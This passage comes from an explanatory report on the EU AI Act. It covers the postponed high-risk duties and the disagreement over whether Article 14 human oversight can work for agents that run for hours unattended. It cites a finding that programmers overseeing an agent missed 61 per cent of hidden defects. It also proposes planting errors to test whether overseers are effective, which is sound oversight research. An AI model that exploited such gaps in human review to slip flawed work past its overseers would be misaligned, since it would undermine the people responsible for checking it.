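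The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In June 2026, the Council of the EU gave final approval to delaying them until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Papers that give August 2026 as the start date are outdated.

It is not settled how Article 14 applies to agents that work for hours without a person involved. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to run largely on their own. Baum and colleagues say that limits set beforehand arguably satisfy Article 14, because the escalation conditions still bring a person in while the system runs.

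Mitchell and colleagues raise the more practical problem that such rules do little to address whether overseers can realistically do what is required of them. The programmers who missed 61 per cent of the hidden defects could read the code, question the agent and change its work, and they knew the checks were incomplete. A company preparing for December 2027 therefore has reason to plant errors in its overseers' ordinary work and count how many they stop, as well as giving them the power to intervene.
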